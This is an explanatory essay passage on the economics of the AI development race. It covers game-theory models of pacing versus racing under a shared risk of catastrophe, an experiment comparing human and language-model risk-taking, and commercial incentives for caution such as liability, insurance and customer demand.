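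The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but might lose everything. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk.

In the 90% group, two players who always chose safe moves could expect 59 units each in a race of average length, and two who always chose unsafe moves could expect about 7 each. Yet people in this group made unsafe moves 56.4% of the time, compared with 55.8% in the 60% group and 64.0% in the 10% group.

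Before collecting data, the researchers publicly recorded their predictions that people would play more safely at a 90% risk than at a 60% risk, and that people's general willingness to gamble would influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The findings about rivals and falling behind come from patterns the researchers looked for afterwards, in 2,888 decisions from the second round on.

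The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe moves is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. But this result was only just statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, being further behind was estimated to lower the odds of another unsafe move.

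The experiment's rules may also explain part of the effect. An unsafe move always paid 1.4 units more in that round, and only winners risked losing their money, so a player who expected to lose had no reason to be safe. A real AI company that falls behind would still suffer in a disaster it helped cause. No group played without a rival, so we also can't tell how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

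### Language models in the same game

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran seven language models through the two-player game. They recorded 60 players' worth of moves for each model and compared the first five rounds with those of the 340 people. The models differed enormously:

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
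| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, came between the other two Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe moves almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its behavior was much closer to the theory's predictions than people's was. Pham and colleagues calculate that players who copy successful strategies should be unsafe about 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%.

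Another 180 races had three to five players and used two of the models. The rate of unsafe moves did not rise steadily with the number of players. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, it was unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. This may be because players took the lead by making unsafe moves.

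Changing the description of the executive from very cautious to very fond of risk had the largest effect, raising unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only on an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

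## When a shared risk of disaster slows rivals down

A disaster that ruined the whole AI industry would also ruin the company that caused it, so even a company that cares only about profit has some reason to hold back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum that January. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". By July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the leading laboratories broadly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that none could risk slowing down alone.

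### Companies A and B with a common danger

In the earlier example, A and B shared a market worth 10. They got 5 each if they moved at the same speed, but if only one raced, it got 8 and the other got 2. Now suppose that racing creates a single danger to both companies instead of separate accidents. If either company races, there is a 50% chance that AI destroys the industry and leaves both companies worth nothing. The danger comes from the most advanced AI in existence, so the chance is still 50% if both race.

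| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 5, B 5 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 1 | A 2.5, B 2.5 |

If B paces, A earns 5 by pacing and only 4 by racing, so it is now an equilibrium for both to pace. But if B races, A earns 1 by pacing and 2.5 by racing, so it is also an equilibrium for both to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, so a hunter who doesn't trust the others to help will go after a rabbit alone.

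Which game the companies are in depends on the size of the danger. Racing alone is worth 8 times the chance of survival, which drops below 5 when the chance of disaster passes 37.5%. If the chance of disaster is lower than that, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* makes the same argument about superhuman AI. If a company thinks disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero". The fear of losing to a rival doesn't affect this threshold, because a company deciding whether to break a mutual pause compares winning with nobody building the AI, but it does make the rival harder to trust.

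*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose the first company to launch a powerful AI has a 60% chance of winning 100 and a 40% chance of a failure that costs each company 200. Launching costs 10. A company that launches first can expect 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, but if its rival launches first, it can expect −80. So it launches, although it expects to lose. If a failure cost each company 400, the figures would be −110 and −160, and launching first would still be better by 50. The expected loss from a disaster is the same whichever company launches, so Tan concludes that even an enormous shared disaster would not deter companies from launching.

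The algebra is right, but it applies only when the rival will launch an equally dangerous AI if this company doesn't. This is the "B races" column of the table, where A's restraint protects nobody. A shared danger can slow companies down only if one company's restraint affects what the other does.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In the example, A and B choose only once, so neither can respond to the other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, models two firms that can change speed at any time. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and sees at once what the other is doing. A safety threshold marks how capable AI can be without putting the firms in danger. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. Once the more capable firm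 passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard λ, the rate per year at which a disaster occurs if it hasn't happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

In the model, a firm's yearly profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Racing raises the firm's profit at rate α, and a rival's racing lowers it at rate β. α is assumed to be larger than β, so both firms earn more as both advance.

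To see when pacing is better, suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold, g is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2 (invented figures). Both firms start exactly at the threshold. If they both race, their profits grow at 10% a year (α − β). If they both pace at the speed of the threshold, profits grow at 5% and there is no danger. Racing therefore gains them 5 points of growth and costs them the hazard, and pacing is at least as good when

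λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

This inequality compares what the firms earn when they act alike, which, as in the prisoner's dilemma, isn't enough to predict what each will do. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year and the firms discount future profits at 20% a year. If both pace, each is worth 6.7 times its current yearly profit. If one firm could race while its rival kept pacing, it would, because it would then be worth 10 times its profit. But if its rival responded at once by racing too, it would be worth only 5 times its profit and would have done better to pace.

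Fudenberg and Koh find that, because the rival can respond, pacing becomes an equilibrium at exactly the hazard where it starts to benefit the rivals jointly. Racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 15% here.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 6.7 | 7.7 | Racing only |
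| 10% a year | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% a year | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

The two cutoffs differ because a firm that slows down regains lost profit growth only if its rival does the same. Dropping from full speed to half speed lowers a firm's profit growth by 15 points. If its rival also slows down, it regains 10 of them, so a hazard of 5% is enough to make slowing down worthwhile. A leader whose rival never slows down regains nothing, so it holds back only if the hazard is above 15%. A firm that is level with such a rival can't reduce the danger at all, because the rival's AI is already past the threshold.

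When the shared risk of disaster is between 5% and 15%, both firms would rather slow down together, but each will race if it expects the other to. Talk could therefore matter more here than in the prisoner's dilemma. If Amodei, Altman and Musk are in this range, they would only need to convince one another that they intend to slow down.

Pacing can still be hard to reach when one firm starts ahead. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader has to wait while the firm behind races to catch up. The leader has no reason to wait unless it expects its rival to stop racing once they are level. In one of the paper's examples, slowing until the rival catches up and then racing again is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing throughout.

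It may also be too late for a shared risk to slow rivals down. Two tied firms that are already past the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With the figures above and a hazard of 10%, they will pause if the wait is shorter than about 2.3 years. If it is longer, they will race on, although they would have paced had they started at the threshold. Even with a hazard of 20%, the limit is about four years. Companies that would accept a slowdown today might therefore reject one in a few years if capability keeps advancing faster than safety.

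Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms have to give up less speed. If g were 0.9, the cutoffs would fall from 5% and 15% to 1% and 3%. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance past the threshold, the racing equilibrium still exists at low enough risk, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

The model's least realistic assumption is that both firms know exactly where the threshold is. Nobody can measure how capable an AI system must be before existing safeguards fail, so two companies that both want to stay below that level could sincerely disagree about whether one of them has passed it.

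### What rivals can see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not be able to respond to them right away. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when each firm's capability stays hidden from its rival for a fixed time. A firm that secretly races for a year while its rival moves at half speed gains a lead of half a year's work, and it keeps that lead after the rival finds out and starts racing too.

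Their formula shows how much secrecy pacing can survive. With the same invented figures as before:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay before rivals find out |
|---|---|
| 6% a year | 8 months |
| 8% a year | 2.2 years |
| 10% a year | 4 years |
| 15% a year or more | No limit |

If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, which may be more realistic for AI, the first limit would be about 25 days and the third about five months. Racing remains an equilibrium no matter how quickly rivals find out.

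Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a company's unreleased models could shorten the delay. Amodei and Altman both promised such access in September, mainly as a check on safety. On Fudenberg and Koh's argument, it would also reassure competitors, even if the evaluators never found a fault, as long as competitors learned roughly how capable the unreleased models were. Fudenberg and Koh may underestimate the need for such access, because their analysis assumes that an unreleased model is harmless and earns nothing. In practice, a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the model could cause an accident inside the company.

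More openness doesn't always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's July model, stopping is permanent, and news that a firm has stopped takes a random time to reach its rival. If the news travels too slowly, a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, so racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. The firms also suspect each other of being the kind of company that would never stop. In one example, a year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster, and each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable. The outcome depends on how long the news takes:

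- If it takes more than about 28 months on average, two reasonable firms can both stop on the same date, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous.
- If it takes between 7 and 28 months, each prefers to keep racing until it has seen the other stop, so neither stops.
- If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first is worthwhile, since a reasonable rival will soon follow.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, because each company might be tempted to wait for the other. The example assumes an extreme danger and very little trust. With more trust, the companies can coordinate at detection speeds where they fail to in this example.

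How much warning a company or country needs can also change during a slowdown. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one of them six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would learn less from the leader as the gap closed. But if both pause while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months, a secret restart becomes faster. After two years, the follower could close the same gap in 5.7 months. The countries need at least 6.9 months to respond, so the agreement stops holding after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to about 32 months, but if the cost doubled, the countries would never agree to it. These dates depend on assumed costs and payoffs, but a similar trend is plausible for companies. A pause on research that lets data center construction continue will need closer monitoring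 each year.

### Three laboratories and a prize

The Texas A&M economist Li Gan distinguishes two reasons why companies that share a danger still race. In Gan's model, three laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of a machine learning engineer and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys all three, but a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a large commercial prize.

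If one of the three labs delays its finish by a month, it loses 0.25% of its expected value because its income arrives later, and another 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. The delay also reduces the hazard, but only a third as much as if all three labs had delayed. The lab therefore delays only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, for example by raising the chance of survival from 50% to about 54%.

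A common rule that delays all three labs doesn't change anyone's chance of the prize. The industry then loses only the 0.25% and gets the full reduction in hazard, so it keeps delaying as long as another month reduces the hazard by more than 0.25%. The labs would accept such a rule even if they cared only about their combined profit.

Gan also calculates what would happen if only one of the two pressures existed. In the second row below, labs compete for the prize but count the full danger from their own research. In the third row, speed doesn't affect who wins the prize, but each lab still counts only a third of the danger.

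| | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. The share of that reduction due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other. If a lab counts only a third of the danger, the danger must be three times as large to outweigh any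 given gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize.

### How much of this is assumption

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with the number of companies and the judgment that strict regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. He also assumed that racing labs put half of their compute into research, that the prize is half of what the industry will be worth, and that labs discount the future at 3% a year. He then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that labs in the model would race as fast as he had assumed. With that setting, a one-year head start over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. The model can therefore show what would explain a race of that speed, but it is not evidence that AI companies are in one.

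The starting risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe at full speed, matters most. If it is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 points, and the contest's average share falls from 65% to 44%. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of catastrophe, but these aren't specific to a takeoff at full speed. The model can't reproduce the assumed race if the starting risk is below about 12%, because impatience and the externality alone would make labs go faster than they do in that race.

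Delay also helps only if people learn how to make AI safer in the meantime. In the model, half of this learning happens as time passes, without any dedicated compute. Without any safety learning, waiting would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If it continued afterwards, the benefit of a slow takeoff would depend on what companies did next.

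The 69-month figure also relies on the hard-to-believe assumption that the labs' compute keeps doubling every six months, which makes it almost 3,000 times larger by the end. Labs that put 0.06% of their compute into research finish only because of this growth. Investors would have to pay for nearly six years of it while the models improved very slowly at first. If they refused, takeoff would take much longer, or the labs would give up the rule. A milder rule that delays takeoff by at most a year is easier to imagine. Under it, the labs would put 7.7% of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

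Making AI development safer without limiting its speed has a smaller effect in this model, because labs respond by racing faster. If every lab had to put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, the share going to research would rise from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan expects the same result from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which includes safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

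### One lab slows down

If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule and the others are free to respond, Gan calculates that the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A smaller cut by one lab, to 10%, lowers the chance to 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule at 10%.

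Most of the effect comes from the restrained lab itself. If its rivals had not reacted, the chance would still have fallen to about 61%, because each lab in the model adds its own separate danger and having one fewer in the race always helps. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable AI, so a firm that slows down while a rival doesn't makes nobody safer. Treating the dangers as separate makes sense if the fear is that several companies could each lose control of a system. If the danger instead begins at a level of capability that nobody has reached, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits better, because only the leader can set it off.

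How rivals respond also depends on the size of the prize. With these figures they barely react to a small cut by one lab, and if the prize were smaller they would speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In both models rivals slow down when a competitor does, though by different amounts. Neither model has been fitted to how AI companies have responded to one another.

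### Publishing every discovery

If labs published all their capability research immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule without needing the rule. Gan calls this the ideal form of open source. It ends the contest for a lead and removes the externality, because a lab that slows down delays all three labs. Each month of delay then reduces the danger as much as it would under a common rule.

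Real open source falls short of this, because a company that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and one that keeps its best ideas private can still get ahead. Publication also helps foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. The model also omits criminals and others who might misuse what the labs publish, because Gan interprets the danger as AI systems that escape their developers' control. Each lab would do best if the others published everything while it kept its own discoveries secret, so full publication would itself need an agreement or a law.

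The evaluators in Fudenberg and Koh's argument could tell rivals that a company's models are ahead without revealing the discoveries that would help them catch up. Their evaluations deter secret racing, but the company keeps the advantage of being first.

### When companies disagree about the danger or don't bear it

Almost all of these models assume that the players agree about the risk. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also assumes this, and finds that cooperation between two countries becomes more stable when the perceived risk of hurrying exceeds the advantage of being first. Suppose instead that one of Fudenberg and Koh's firms believes the hazard is 10% a year and the other believes it is 2%. The second firm values racing at 8.3 times its current profit and pacing at 6.7, so it races whatever the first one does. The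 first firm can't make itself safer by falling behind, so it races as well. Because the less worried firm's choice determines what both do, evidence that changed its mind about the risk would do more to slow them down than making the other firm more worried.

Disagreement about who is careful can be worse still, and rivals can each sincerely believe they are the most careful even though they can't all be right. Suppose each company in Tan's model thinks its own AI has a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. If each company would lose 200 in a disaster, each expects getting there first to reduce its expected loss by 20% of 200, or 40. If it would lose 400, the reduction would be 80. The size of the disaster no longer cancels out, so the more a company fears it, the more it hurries. Tan calls this a "saviour premium" and finds signs of it in how Amodei, Musk and Altman have justified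 building AI themselves.

Companies may also escape part of the harm. If a disaster would cost a firm half of its future profits instead of all of them, the annual risk has to be about twice as high before pacing is profitable, or 10% instead of 5% in the earlier example. If a failure mainly hurts the company that suffers it, the others may still wait to see what happens. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms launch too early, but also that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Holding back for this reason works only if everyone survives the first attempt.

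Even companies that would lose everything in a disaster consider only their own losses. At a hazard of 3% a year, racing is the more profitable choice for both firms in the example, although ten years of it carry a 26% chance of disaster. The public, which receives only part of the benefit and could lose far more than the firms are worth, might want them to pace even if the hazard were much lower. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also bore society's losses. Tan proposes using legal liability to make them bear those losses, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and no court could collect after a disaster that destroyed everything. Tan answers that the same faults cause both small and large accidents, so a company that expects to pay for the small ones will also prevent some of the large ones.

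## When holding back is profitable

A company can have commercial reasons to go slowly even if AI never causes a disaster. A new model may take sales from the company's older one, a faulty model can lead to lawsuits, and some customers and employees prefer a careful company.

### The product a company already sells

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist and to a firm with no existing earnings to lose. Suppose one company sells the only AI model on the market and earns $6 billion a year from it. A better model would earn $10 billion, but nobody would buy the old one, so the company would gain only $4 billion. A newcomer with the same invention would gain the full $10 billion. If the better model costs the equivalent of $7 billion a year to develop, the newcomer will develop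 it and the monopolist won't. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive to innovate the replacement effect.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could bring out the better product. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). If a newcomer launches the better model and the old one still finds buyers, the two companies compete on price and earn less in total than a single seller would.

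| Who develops the better model | Existing company earns | Newcomer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 0 |
| The existing company | 10 | 0 |
| The newcomer | 2 | 5 |

Making the invention first is worth 8 to the existing company (10 instead of 2) but only 5 to the newcomer, so the existing company will spend more to win. This holds whenever one seller would earn more than two competing sellers would together. A year later, Jennifer Reinganum showed that the newcomer may still try harder if the invention would completely replace the old product and nobody knows when the research will succeed. The existing company keeps earning its 6 a year until the research succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry.

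The company in Gilbert and Newbery's analysis can use a patent to keep the newcomer out, even if it never uses the invention. AI developers have no patent on a level of capability, so a company that builds a better model but doesn't release it doesn't stop others from building one. A developer's protection is the trouble customers would have in leaving. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on test scores has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, while switching costs last. A developer that wants to keep rivals out therefore has to release its models and get customers to build on them.

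Google had the largest existing business to protect, and chatbots threatened it because people who use them make fewer searches and see fewer advertisements. Google had built conversational models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but it didn't open its own chatbot to the public until 2023. The replacement effect would explain why Google waited and then hurried, though fear of embarrassing errors would explain the delay equally well.

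The effect is probably weak while there are several frontier developers. Each new Claude takes sales from the previous Claude, but a new Gemini or ChatGPT would take those sales anyway. The effect would be stronger if the developers merged or one got far ahead, which is another reason to expect a more concentrated industry to move more slowly.

### Limiting output to protect profit

The American economist Thorstein Veblen distinguished industry, which makes goods, from business, which makes money, and argued that owners routinely limit industry to keep prices up. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) he called this a "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency", a phrase that radical trade unionists had used for working slowly on purpose. For example, a factory that can make up to 100 machines at a cost of $10 each might be able to sell all 100 at $20 or 60 at $40. Its profit would be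 $1,000 at full capacity and $1,800 at 60%.

Jonathan Nitzan and Shimshon Bichler argue in *Capital as Power* (2009) that large companies try to beat the average rather than earn as much as possible. Suppose a company and the average firm are both worth 100, and both would grow by 10% if everyone produced freely. If the company restricts something the others need, it might grow by only 4% while the average firm shrinks by 2%. The company is then worth 104 instead of 110, but it is about 6% larger than the average firm instead of the same size. On this theory, the company prefers the second outcome because capital measures power over others.

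AI fits Veblen's description badly. Developers cut prices to match one another, and the cloud companies are building data centers as fast as they can get parts. Nitzan and Bichler can explain this more easily, because they recognize that a company may also beat the average by building new capacity or buying other firms. But they consider new capacity the least reliable method, since it tends to end in a glut, and the AI boom consists largely of new capacity. Their theory also allows for both expansion and restriction, so we can't use it to predict which will happen next year.

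Most leading developers keep their models' internal parameters secret and forbid customers to use the models' output to train competing systems. These restrictions slow rivals down without slowing the developer. Veblen's argument would apply much better to a slowdown by the whole industry, which could stop prices from falling. Critics have this in mind when they call a joint slowdown a cartel. Shares in several cloud companies rose on the first trading day after Amodei proposed such a slowdown.

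### Savings on compute

Slower research also costs less. Using 12% less short-term compute would have eliminated Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, provided the company didn't need that compute to serve customers.

Waiting can also make the same model cheaper to train. Suppose a training run costs $4 billion today, and better chips and methods halve the price every year. A six-month wait then saves about $1.2 billion. But in the earlier example of a delayed release, the new model would have brought in an extra $2 billion a month, so the wait would cost $12 billion in revenue. Waiting would be profitable only if the new model added less than about $0.2 billion a month.

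Holding back could become profitable if customers stopped paying much for better models. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a costly race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. There are some signs that buyers are watching their spending. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 23% of the businesses surveyed in September named the price of tokens, the units in which developers bill for AI use, as a factor in choosing infrastructure, up from 11% in August. Only 10% had a finance-reviewed figure for the return on their AI infrastructure, yet 63% planned to adopt a new platform within a year.

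### Lawsuits and insurance

If a company has to pay for the harm its products do, caution can save it money. Suppose two more months of testing would cost $500 million in lost revenue and cut the chance of causing $10 billion of harm from 8% to 2%. If the company had to pay for all of the harm, the testing would save it $600 million in damages on average, more than the lost revenue, so it would wait. If the victims could prove their case only half the time, the testing would save only $300 million, so the company would release the model now.

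The rules of proof therefore affect how long testing is profitable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that from December 9, 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability. An injured person has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The rules compensate individuals, so a business that loses money because of a faulty model still depends on its contract with the developer.

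Lawsuits have cost AI developers little so far compared with their revenue. Anthropic's prospectus mentions a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). That equals about eight days of the company's revenue in the third quarter. Because the case concerned copyright, it gave developers a reason to be careful about their training material, but not about what their models might do.

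Insurers can reward caution by charging careful companies less, but many would rather not cover AI at all. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers were preparing to exclude it. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found that the market was divided and that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through the policies that cover businesses for accidents and professional mistakes.

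An exclusion leaves the risk with the business that uses AI, which may then use less AI or ask the developer to promise compensation. Sellers notes that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover certain claims against customers without an upper limit. Such a promise gives the developer a stronger reason to test, because it must cover those losses itself.

The effect on the pace of research is less clear. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Allen (2026) wants the government to help create a market for AI insurance so that businesses will adopt AI faster. If he is right, a lack of insurance slows the use of AI, which would leave developers with less revenue but more chips for research. Good insurance would reward careful developers and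 also speed up sales, which one might not expect of a safety measure.

### How much customers would have to care

Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and what companies want to buy. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. If enough of them do, the race between companies A and B changes completely. In the original example, each earned 1 more by racing than by pacing, whatever the other did. Suppose that when only one of them races, customers who prefer a careful company move 1.5 of the 10 in sales to the one that paces:

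| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 5, B 5 | A 1.5, B 4.5 |
| **A races** | A 4.5, B 1.5 | A 1, B 1 |

Now A and B each do better by pacing, whatever the other does, so both slow down without an agreement or trust in each other. Any shift of more than 1 (a tenth of the market) is enough. Customers don't have to abandon the racing company, which still sells more than its rival, but they have to care about caution itself and be able to see which company is cautious.

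There is decent evidence that businesses care about reliability. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports surveys of organizations that use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The share that allowed agents to make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, was 75% in July and 56% in August. The drop may partly reflect who answered, but it at least suggests that buyers are not simply becoming more trusting as the models improve.

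Evidence that customers pay for safety in a wider sense is harder to find. PitchBook credits Anthropic with 54% of the corporate market for AI coding tools, but it attributes customers' loyalty to how deeply Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is built into their software and compliance systems. Customers would also stay with a reckless supplier if leaving were expensive. To tell whether they stay for safety or because switching is expensive, one would need to compare companies with equally good models but different safety records, and no such comparison exists.

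Anthropic and OpenAI's promises to slow down worried some of their startup customers, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Those customers have good reason to worry if they have planned their products around next year's models.

A government can also punish a supplier for restricting how its technology is used. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, as Nolan reports. The company also warns that its views on safety could bring worse treatment in government contracts, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Refusing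 certain uses is different from developing slowly, but both contribute to the reputation that is supposed to attract buyers.

Sometimes what customers want conflicts with a safeguard. Anthropic needs records of what its most capable models are asked to do so that it can catch people who use them for fraud or cyberattacks, but many businesses insist on zero data retention, meaning the developer keeps no such records. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) observes that these terms can matter more to a buyer than test scores, and Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems that held back Anthropic's sales in the third quarter.

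Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes the compromise. The company worked with more than 100 customers on a system that stores the records in a cloud account the customer controls. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models. Commercial pressure led Anthropic to develop a safeguard that more customers will accept, and to keep fewer records in the meantime than it wanted.

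### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can spread precautions as well as remove them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he explains what he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, the practice attracts good people, and other companies copy it so as not to lose them. He stresses that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

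His main example is recruitment. Many people who join Anthropic do so partly because of some practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in X after a few candidates have said so. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

This follows the same pattern as Marx's account of how new production methods spread. The first company to adopt a precaution gains an advantage, which disappears once the others adopt it too. By then, any company that dropped it would be at a disadvantage, while the expense no longer puts anyone behind because everyone bears it. The mechanism should work best for inexpensive practices that job candidates can see, such as publishing a safety policy. It should work less well for slowing down, since many researchers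 want to work on the most capable models.

Amodei has a stake in the matter, and he doesn't name X or the companies. A company that becomes "more interested" may change only what it tells applicants. There is little independent evidence about staff. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that Amodei joined the employees who signed the July statement about pacing, but those employees didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". The signers still worked at four competing companies, so their signatures don't show that a more careful employer would attract them.

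Amodei admits a larger difficulty. A leading company has more influence over others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Critics reply that Anthropic's reputation attracts people to capability research that they would have refused to do elsewhere. To know who is right, we would have to compare the precautions that rivals copied from Anthropic with how much it sped up everyone's progress, and nobody has measured either.

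### Sacks's answer to the companies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, argues that companies that want to slow down should simply do it. In September, he responded to Amodei's and Altman's calls for slower development by writing that, since their companies are the frontier, the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for them "to agree not to build it". Constantin reports that Sacks opposed giving the companies anything in return, such as an exemption from competition law or a government approval process to replace product liability. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline them.

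In an interview published in *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, an interviewee described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly that leads in market share, revenue growth and capability. He said companies have a basic duty to make their products safe, reliable and predictable, and he suspected the two companies of using safety to bargain with the US government.

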